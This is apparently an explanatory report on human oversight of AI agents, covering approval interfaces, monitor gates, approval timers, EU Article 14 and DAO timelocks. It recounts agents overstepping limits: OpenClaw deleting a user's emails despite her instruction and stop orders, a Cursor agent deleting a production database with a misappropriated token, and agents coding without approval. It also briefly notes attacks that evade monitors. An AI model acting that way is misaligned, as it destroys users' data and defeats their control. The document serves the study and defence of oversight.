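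Earlier designs tracked data to block bad actions without involving a person. One of them, CaMeL, performed poorly on ordinary AgentDyn tasks in the ActGov tests. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, CaMeL separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (what information passes through those steps) and restricts how outside data can influence the agent. In the invoice example, the vendor's note could supply a figure for the reconciliation, but its text shouldn't be able to add a copying step.

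Fides, a similar design, labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which describes Fides, acknowledges the same tendency to include too much. If a model's response inherits the label of every message in its input, secrets stay labelled, but one confidential message can restrict everything the agent writes afterwards. One remedy is to identify the messages that influenced the response and regenerate it from those alone, so that it can carry a less restrictive label.

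### Four interfaces for the same decision

Hossain and colleagues tested the interface with 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, who approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each participant used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on violations, for 960 decisions in total. Two thirds of the violations were cumulative.

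The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of events. The fourth, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the decision. It displayed the user's restriction as a quote at the top, the exact transfer awaiting approval, and a sentence or two on the combined effect, with links to the supporting events. For report.csv, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. It didn't label this a violation, so the participant still had to decide whether it was one.

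| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the conventional prompt, but the median decision time more than doubled and participants rated the work as much more demanding.

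The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain. Participants approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger could be much better than the log or slightly worse. Only 20 people used each interface, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The small drop in approvals of harmless requests, from 105 to 103 of 120, is just as uncertain.

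Participants also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, but speed is weak evidence of good oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. The last tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. In the ledger study, confidence matched accuracy slightly more closely among ledger users than among log users.

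When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. For example, the agent might have put the raw rows into a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet into a chart and the chart into a slide deck. One sentence may be too short to explain why the deck is a problem, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

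Even with the ledger, people approved about one unsafe request in four and refused about one harmless request in seven. Half of the requests in the study were violations, a far higher share than in ordinary work. In the earlier hypothetical case of 10,000 actions with 10 violations, reviewers with the same error rates would stop seven or eight violations and about 1,400 harmless actions. Their error rates would probably change, though, because people who learn that nearly every request is harmless tend to refuse less of everything. Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers each saw a single planted command, and only 13.6% of them refused it.

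### The monitor as a gate

Hossain and colleagues assumed in this experiment that the ledger's statements were correct. In real use, the monitor has to find the violations itself, and the reviewer never sees the ones it misses. The researchers therefore tested the monitor separately on 120 violating actions and 120 harmless ones.

The monitor flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), including 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. It missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the harmless actions, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The researchers' gate blocks unknowns as well as violations, so at these rates it would stop 94% of violating actions and about 6% of harmless ones.

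The researchers then ran two small language models as agents, with the gate on and with every action approved automatically.

| Agent's model | Attacked runs with an unsafe effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% → 5.0% | 104 → 100 of 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.3% → 5.8% | 110 → 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented about nine in ten unsafe effects, and each agent lost only four harmless tasks in 120 because of it. The comparison shows what the gate adds when nobody is reviewing, but not what it would add if an attentive person were.

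With parts of the monitor removed, it detected 60% of cumulative violations without the links between files and 20% without any memory of earlier steps. Without access to the user's own policy, detection fell to 37.5% and false alerts tripled. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for the restriction the user stated.

The monitor depends on complete records. When the researchers withheld some of them, it detected only 64% of cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. Complete records may be hard to get, since *guardscope* found gaps in coverage. Attacks designed to evade the monitor lowered detection to 75%. The 120 violating actions were scripted variations on 24 templates, so they vary less than 120 separately written actions would.

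Hossain and colleagues recommend letting the gate decide the clear cases and sending the unknown ones to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. This should preserve some of the harmless work the gate now blocks. It would also fill the reviewer's queue with the hardest cases to judge, and they didn't test how well people handle those.

### Rules that people set in advance

Another way to reduce the load on reviewers is to have them state once, when they aren't in the middle of a task, what an agent may do, and have software apply those rules from then on. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this idea in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software.

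Each participant supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant proposed 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three designs:

- Participants in the first group approved or refused every action.
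- In the second group, a model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the participant.
- Participants in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
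|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model review | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Own rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. Their adjusted blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than under model review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed nearly all the required actions under every design.

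The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the participants. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

That leaves a puzzle, because people in the first group also had to answer a prompt for every overreach action, and they approved only 40%. People with their own rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Part of this gap comes from who received the prompts. Someone who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompt about the bank account, so their likely refusal isn't counted in the 67%. But counting all 245 actions, including those that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the overreach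 still ran.

Overreach made up about half of the third group's prompts, compared with 39% in the first group, so a lower rate of overreach doesn't explain why the third group approved more. Yan's data can't show the reason. People who had just chosen "ask" may have relaxed because they took the prompt as a sign that their safeguard was working, but the study didn't test this.

Choosing "ask" was reasonable given what participants knew. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride they had requested. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked only overreach in the simulated day, but participants could not have known this when they wrote the rule. Only 10 of 35 chose "never" for private information. Narrower rules, based on an amount or a recipient, might be easier to commit to.

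Some of the approvals weren't really mistakes, because Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as overreach. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which plenty of users would welcome. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of people approved it when asked. Excluding that call, the approval rates at the prompts are 32% for people who reviewed each action, 40% for those with model review and 61% for those with their own rules, so the order of the groups stays the same. People with their own rules also approved 74% of requests to read private messages, roughly twice the rate among people who reviewed each action.

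In the second group, the model asked participants about all seven overreach actions in this small set and three of the 11 required actions. Participants approved the overreach actions 46% of the time. If the model had refused all ten actions instead of asking, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also the three required actions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the agent can find another way to do its task after a wrong refusal.

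Participants had none of their own money or messages at stake, and the sessions lasted about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra people for the own-rules group after the initial random assignment. The first 100 submissions, from before that change, show a similar result, with the own-rules group blocking 25 points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

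In a real product, software would have to assign each tool to a category, which would add another source of error. Yan built a classifier to do this but used fixed categories in the experiment with people. In a separate test, a "never" rule that relied on the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced that to 11%, but tools the classifier confidently misclassified still got through.

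### How developers handle prompts at work

People who use agents every day describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some check only one detail, such as the file name. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people seldom understate how careful they are, so the share who read requests carefully is probably below 48%.

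Around 77% of practitioners look more closely when an agent proposes to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. These habits should help with local violations, but they would do little in the report.csv case, because the user expects the agent to send the auditor a file.

Time pressure and repeated requests make people review less carefully. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they read nothing, tested the result and shipped it. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent. About 42% of respondents sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning, or read less of it, because they are short of time, tired or shown too much information.

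Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools that learn from past decisions shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a standing preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learned from a tired reviewer's approvals would approve the same actions automatically, so the reviewer couldn't refuse them later, when less tired.

A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Refusing to let an agent open a password file might mean "don't open this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and a single "deny" button doesn't distinguish between them. Even an agent told not to work around a refusal has to infer how much the person meant to rule out.

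About 52% of respondents check the result after the agent has finished. They can see more by then, but they can still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants tested the work and looked over the results, but none of their checks produced the evidence needed to reveal a hidden fault. Some misread the evidence they did produce. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal. A log showing that a reviewer opened the files and ran the tests is therefore weak evidence that the review worked.

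Reviewers could also decide partway through a task. In an experiment by Jieyu Zhou and others that Salerno and colleagues describe, 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when a single early error might force the agent to start again. This preference doesn't show that reviewers judge more accurately partway through, and they don't always see more at an earlier checkpoint. If the agent had asked before copying the raw rows into report.csv, the reviewer would have seen an ordinary file operation inside the company, because the copying became harmful only when the agent proposed to send the file.

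### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm and 49 as demonstrated attacks. The other 83 described weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

Problems with user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions had run with automatic approval, mostly because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports involved both problems.

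The 31 uninformative prompts more closely resemble the problem in the ledger study. They showed a command but not its effects, the same difficulty as with "make clean". In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a build command runs a malicious script from an outside library, and the script reads the user's login key and alters their settings.

These counts don't show how often human review fails, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a refusal that worked. Better prompts would address only part of the problem, since the model's mistakes contributed to 168 of the reports and limits in the agent software's guardrails contributed to 218. Many reports were counted under more than one cause.

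The reports do show why the timing of a decision matters. Among the incidents and attacks where the outcome is known, 40% of users couldn't fully recover what they had lost. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the user decide later, while the damage can still be undone. The agent's changes go into a holding area, and the agent works as if they were real. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. YoloFS can still prompt the user for permission before the agent reads a sensitive file, because reading a secret can't be undone.

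Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the agent judged that the changes fit its goal, but they stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, and interrupted the user less. The user still has to recognise a bad change in the list at the end, which the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* struggled to do. Like Caper, YoloFS can't undo an email, so it would not have kept the raw invoice rows from the auditor.

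### What EU law asks of the human overseer

Lawmakers have also had to say what a human reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people assigned to this work must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

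- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it operates;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under EU safety law, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The first group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. It would probably include an agent that screens job applicants but not one that reconciles invoices.

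Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, but an approval prompt is an obvious way to let someone override a system. The experiments show that a prompt alone doesn't ensure people will stop unsafe actions. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people given the conventional prompt could refuse any request, but they approved 55% of the unsafe ones. The requirement that overseers can interpret the output has better experimental support, since showing people the user's restriction and the task history coincided with a much lower rate of unsafe approvals.

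The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weaker. A third of the practitioners who responded to Salerno and colleagues knew that they had become less careful, but knowing this hadn't restored their attention. Yan's participants felt in control whether they blocked 60% or 40% of the overreach. A developer could train overseers about automation bias, record their attendance, and still have reviewers who approve most of what they see.

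*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes ways to test compliance that range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that an "approve" and a "deny" button exist. An experiment with planted violations would produce a figure like the ledger's 24.2%, but Article 14 gives no threshold for judging whether that counts as effective. Test designers would also have to choose how rare to make the violations, and a test in which half the requests are unsafe would overstate how well reviewers perform when violations are rare.

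The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Suppose a company applied the same rule to its agents' proposals and gave both reviewers the ledger. If the reviewers' errors were independent, both would approve only about 6% of unsafe requests, but also only about 74% of harmless ones. Real errors would overlap, because both would read the same sentence and could miss the same chain of steps.

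Article 14 also sets no minimum time for a decision. Reviewers with the log or the ledger took more than half a minute on a typical request, so an overseer with a shorter limit could be shown all the relevant facts without having time to use them.

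## Approval timers and stops that come too late

Some coding agents limit how long the user has to answer. Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules go ahead with a plan if the user doesn't reply, while the code editor Cursor treats an unanswered request to change mode as a refusal. These timers aren't security reviews, because the user is approving a plan or a change of mode and nobody is checking a particular command or message against a policy. But a developer could put the same kind of timer on any proposal, and users have described what happens when a timer runs out.

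### Devin, Jules and Cursor

At the start of a session, Devin searches the user's code and usually writes a detailed plan that links to the relevant passages. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, it then waits thirty seconds for feedback before proceeding. Users can change this in the settings, or click "Wait for my approval" to hold a particular plan until they reply.

Cognition once intended to remove the setting. *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced confidence ratings and announced that Devin would wait for approval only when it was unsure of its plan. But the documentation described both the thirty-second wait and the setting in July 2026, and Cognition's (2026) release notes for 19 October to 16 November list no change to either. Confidence would also be a poor basis for skipping a security check. Cognition found that work with the highest rating was twice as likely to end in accepted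 code as work with the lowest, but an agent can be confident in a plan that breaks a rule.

Jules also shows a plan before it writes any code. The user can expand each step, ask for changes or approve the plan. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* says that Jules eventually approves the plan itself if the user navigates away, and that there is "no need to babysit". As of July 2026, the page didn't give the length of the timer, so a user who leaves to check something in the plan can't tell how long they have before it is approved.

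In Cursor, an agent in Plan mode is supposed to research and propose changes without editing code, and it asks the user before switching modes. These requests expire after 15 seconds, according to an August 2026 reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. A notification can alert a user working in another window, but it doesn't extend the deadline. The reply suggests selecting Plan mode before sending the request, or turning on automatic approval of mode changes. Automatic approval covers every mode change, so it would presumably let the agent leave Plan mode and start editing without asking.

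### When a timeout counts as an answer

The user who started that thread had explicitly asked for Plan mode and then switched to another task. When the user came back, the agent had posted a message saying that the user had rejected Plan mode. The user had not rejected anything and had seen no notification.

Another user reported the opposite problem in *Switch Timer is useless*. This user had told the agent to start implementing a finished plan, but the agent's request to leave Plan mode expired. Cursor told the agent that the user had rejected the switch and not to try again. The agent stayed in Plan mode and could not edit the code.

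Cursor refused the switch in both cases. An agent stuck in Plan mode can do little damage, but one that never enters it may start editing without the plan the user wanted. Refusing a request when no one answers is safe only if the agent's current permissions are safe.

A third user reported in *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code* that in February 2026 an agent in Plan mode asked questions, got no answer in time, and began building the plan without approval. It also tried to push changes to a database. A reply called this a known issue that might have returned in a new version, and advised answering before the timeout.

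These individual users' accounts don't show how often such failures happen, but the replies confirm that Cursor reported timeouts as rejections and that agents sometimes kept working after their questions had expired. When users didn't respond, the software treated this as permission in one case and as a refusal in the other two.

OpenAI's Codex distinguishes timeouts from refusals. When its model reviewer, Auto-review, doesn't answer in time, Codex reports a timeout and tells the agent that this alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. The distinction is useful because a timeout, unlike a denial, isn't evidence about the action. The Cursor user who got stuck in Plan mode asked for much the same thing, a result marked "expired" that lets the agent ask again. A gate can still block an action after a timeout without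 telling the agent that somebody rejected it.

### Four defaults on silence

A gate can do one of four things with a proposal that nobody answers.

| Default on silence | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run it | Plans in Devin and Jules | A violation can take effect without review |
| Refuse it | Mode changes in Cursor | Harmless work stops |
| Hold it | Plans in Junie, JetBrains' coding agent | The work waits, and proposals pile up |
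| Pass it to another reviewer | A model or colleague takes over | The new reviewer may know less, or may not answer either |

Letting an agent proceed when no reviewer responds makes the most sense when a mistake would do little harm, but it would be reckless for a bank transfer. Jules, for example, copies the project into a virtual machine before it plans, so a bad plan may only waste some computing and produce a draft that is discarded.

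Holding an action is safer than letting it run when nobody responds, but someone then has to come back to review it. JetBrains says Junie pauses after proposing a plan and waits for the user's input. Claude Code's plan mode also waits, and Anthropic describes keeping a record of who accepted each plan. If plans run by default when nobody responds, there may be no approver to record.

A held proposal can also go out of date. A command to delete all files older than 30 days will match more files on Friday than it did on Monday. The design by Hossain and colleagues ties each approval to the exact arguments the reviewer saw and requires a new check if they change. That wouldn't be enough here, because the command's arguments stay the same while its effect grows. The gate would also have to compare the files matched at approval with those matched when the command runs.

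Jules has something close to the fourth default. In January 2026, Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* announced a second agent that critiques and refines every plan that doesn't require human intervention, before Jules runs any code. Google reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. If that is a relative reduction, a failure rate of 20% would fall to about 18%. The figure measures whether tasks succeed, so it doesn't show how many harmful plans the Critic would stop.

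Passing a proposal to a second reviewer only postpones the choice of default. If that reviewer also fails to answer, the gate still has to run the proposal, refuse it or hold it.

### How many reviews fit in a window

Suppose several proposals arrive together, each with a review window of W seconds, and a reviewer needs t seconds for each one. The reviewer can finish at most

⌊W / t⌋

proposals, which means W divided by t, rounded down. The table applies this to the median decision times in Hossain and colleagues' study of four approval interfaces.

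| Interface | Median time per decision | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 16.3 seconds | 0 | 1 | 7 | 18 |
| Exact arguments | 23.4 seconds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Chronological log | 38.6 seconds | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Ledger | 33.2 seconds | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The volunteers were timed judging single actions, not plans or changes of mode. Choosing whether to enter Plan mode probably takes a few seconds, while checking a detailed coding plan could take many minutes. The volunteers' times are also medians, so half the decisions took longer.

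Even so, the table shows that people using the conventional prompt, which fits into thirty seconds, approved more than twice as many unsafe requests as people using the ledger, which doesn't. A designer who sets a short window first and then looks for an interface that fits may therefore choose the one that works worst.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer starts at once. If a user takes 10 seconds to notice a prompt that expires after 30, 20 seconds remain. That is enough for a typical decision with the conventional prompt, but not with the prompt that shows the exact arguments. A user who is away from the computer can't review even a simple prompt.

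Even when the reviewer never leaves, a queue can let plans run unreviewed. Suppose a developer starts ten agents at once, and each produces a plan that will run after thirty seconds. At 16.3 seconds per plan, the developer has time to review only one before the other nine run.

A longer window helps little if proposals keep arriving faster than the reviewer can handle them. Suppose an agent makes a proposal every 20 seconds and a reviewer with the ledger takes 33.2 seconds over each, in order of arrival. The first proposal to expire before the reviewer finishes it is the eighth with a two-minute window and the 44th with a ten-minute window. In the long run, the reviewer finishes reviewing about 60% of proposals with either window, and if the default is to run, the other 40% take effect without a completed review. An attacker who controls the agent could exploit this by having it make many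 harmless proposals before the harmful one.

Reviewers can also keep up by deciding faster. In Yan's experiment, people who had to allow or refuse every action took about eight seconds per prompt on average, which is fast enough for three decisions in thirty seconds. But they approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. The prompts were short and in plain language, so participants may have had time to read them before approving. With longer prompts and a growing queue, though, approving without reading is the easiest way to clear the backlog, and a dashboard that counts only answered prompts would show this as an improvement.

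### The inbox deletion

In February 2026, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue was running the agent on her Mac mini. She had asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). It had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her larger, real one.

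According to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*, the failure happened during "compaction", which usually means replacing the older part of a long conversation with a summary. The summary can omit an instruction, as can happen in Claude Code. If Yue's instruction was lost this way, that would also explain the weeks of good results, since a small test inbox may never have triggered compaction.

Yue sent the agent messages ordering it to stop, but the deletions continued. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of the messages. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote, and she had to run to the computer.

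Her original request and her orders to stop were both text for the model to act on, and no other software enforced them. Yan cites this case to argue that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who intervenes after the agent has started may be too late.

An enforced gate would have prevented the agent from deleting mail until Yue approved. She had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access to her mail would have been enough. With that access, the mail service would have refused any attempt to delete messages, even after the agent lost her instruction during compaction.

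A stop command also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Shutting down the program on the Mac mini did, but only someone at the machine could do it. Revoking the agent's access at the email provider might have worked from a phone. Either step would have saved only the messages the agent hadn't yet deleted, whereas a veto before the first deletion would have saved them all.

Cognition's 2025 plan for Devin would have weakened user control by replacing a software setting with an instruction to the model. Users who wanted Devin to wait could have told it so in the conversation or recorded a standing preference. The tool permissions that Cognition added on 12 November 2026 are closer to a gate, because a user can set each outside tool to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block".

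### The database deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides booking and payment software to car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

The agent had been doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the production volume without requiring confirmation.

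A person watching the agent would have had little chance of stopping this. Nine seconds is a little over half the median decision time with the conventional prompt. Once the agent had sent the request, stopping the agent would not have recalled it.

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane confirms the rules matched those in Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project. He concludes such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

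A policy engine that enforced only that rule, word for word, would have let the deletion through. The rule banned destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to code, but the agent had sent a web request to Railway. Crane doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running shell commands, so it isn't clear whether an approval prompt could have appeared.

The token's permissions were another place to block the deletion. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that narrower tokens existed, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and this token had the broadest access available. The narrower tokens he describes are mostly limited to a workspace, project or environment. One restricted to staging should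 have been unable to delete the production volume. But a token for managing production domains would have needed access to production, so limiting it to the right project might not have been enough without a separate limit on deletions.

Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. In Anderson's terms, the safeguard was not always invoked. The gap had affected a customer before. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions made on the website.

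When Crane wrote his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup with large gaps in its records. Railway later recovered the database from its disaster backups, and Abdelwahab reports that PocketOS has all its data back. But Crane's customers had already spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Recoverable deletions and held actions

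After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, and it now delays deleting backups too. Replit (2025), a platform for building software with AI, had already started keeping deleted databases for seven days, although users at first had to ask support staff to restore them.

When a deletion is recoverable, someone has to notice the damage before the retention period ends, rather than judge the proposal in seconds. This is often easier, because a missing production database is hard to overlook. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour retention period would have left him nearly two days to spare. But an archive that staff open once a quarter could be permanently lost before anyone looked for it.

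The agent must also be unable to permanently erase deleted data. If the same token can delete a volume and end its retention period, a confused agent may do both while trying to free up space. Even a recoverable deletion takes the service down until someone restores the data, which could cause real harm if the service is a hospital's booking system.

Retention doesn't help once an email has gone out, a recipient has withdrawn a payment or an outsider has read a secret. The gate has to hold actions like these before they run. Crane argues that destructive operations should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the action by text message or email. Typing the name would stop a careless person but not an agent, which can type it too. An agent with access to the user's inbox, as OpenClaw had, could also open an approval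 email and click the link, so the confirmation has to go through a channel that the agent can't use.

Holding only the irreversible actions also shortens the queue. In the earlier example, the agent made a proposal every 20 seconds and the reviewer fell behind. If one proposal in 20 is irreversible, the reviewer gets one every 400 seconds on average. Reviewing them at 33.2 seconds each takes about 8% of the reviewer's time, which leaves time for the slower interfaces that caught more violations. But this works only if the gate recognises which actions are irreversible. By its own account, the agent that deleted the volume had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, so a gate that relied on its description would have classed the deletion as reversible.

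Holding an action for review is a poor default when delay is harmful. If an agent detects that a thief is using a stolen password and proposes to lock the account, waiting until Monday for approval lets the thief use the account all weekend. A company could let the agent lock the account immediately, since an administrator can unlock it later, but require approval to delete it. If an urgent action has no reversible version, the company needs a second reviewer on call who has enough time and information to decide.

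## Blockchain governance: proposals that execute after a fixed delay

Some organisations that run on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, already hold irreversible payments for review, and anyone can read their proposals and votes. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), people who own the organisation's tokens vote on changes to its software and on spending from its treasury. A proposal contains a description for voters and the code that would carry out the decision. In many DAOs, once the vote has passed and a fixed delay has ended, anyone can trigger that code without an official's approval. Reviewers therefore know how long they have to find a violation, and if they miss it, they usually can't get the money back.

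### From submission to execution

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries on the Ethereum blockchain. Half of them vote on an outside platform, and a trusted party then carries out the result. That party is usually a few well-known members who share control of a wallet and can veto a proposal by not signing. The other half vote through smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that apply the rules automatically, so a veto exists only if the designers added one.

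| Stage in a DAO that votes on the blockchain | Length | Who can stop the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, before voting opens | None to 7 days | In some DAOs, the proposer or a body with a veto |
| Vote | Set by each DAO | Voters, and in some DAOs the proposer or a body with a veto |
| Execution delay | None to 3 days | In some DAOs, the proposer or a body with a veto |
| Execution | A single transaction | Nobody |

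Most DAOs accept proposals only from people with enough voting power. Uniswap, a token exchange, requires one million votes to submit a binding proposal and 40 million in favour to pass it, according to its developer documentation. Many DAOs also let anyone cancel a proposal if its author's voting power falls below the minimum before the proposal runs.

After the vote, a smart contract called a timelock holds the proposal for the execution delay. This delay works as an objection window, except that voters have already approved the proposal. Nine of the 24 DAOs that vote on the blockchain have no delay, and 15 of all 48 DAOs have nobody who can block a malicious proposal after it passes.

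BonkDAO, which runs on a different blockchain, had no delay either. According to the security company Halborn, an attacker submitted a proposal in June 2026 that included an undisclosed transfer from BonkDAO's treasury. A proposal needed votes worth only 1% of the token supply. Hypernative (2026), which sells monitoring software, estimates that the attacker bought that share for about $4.1 million. In July, BonkDAO put its loss at $20 million, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*.

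Pahari and colleagues describe the delay mainly as time for users to withdraw their money if they dislike a decision. Unlock Protocol, a membership platform, needed the delay for this purpose in November 2026. A proposal about adding AI tools passed with 60.8% of the vote, but the voting site listed three calls in it that would transfer ownership of contracts to the proposer. Coin Insider's *Unlock Warns Base Users to Revoke Approvals Over Proposal* describes a warning to users to cancel their payment permissions by 30 November, the day before the proposal could run. Withdrawing protects individual users but leaves the treasury exposed.

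### Beanstalk: a delay before the vote

Beanstalk issued a digital coin designed to hold a steady value. Its emergency route let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal once it had been public for 24 hours. According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer assets out of the system, waited, and then borrowed about $350 million through a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. According to Halborn, the loan gave the attacker 79% of the votes, enough to approve the proposal and run it immediately.

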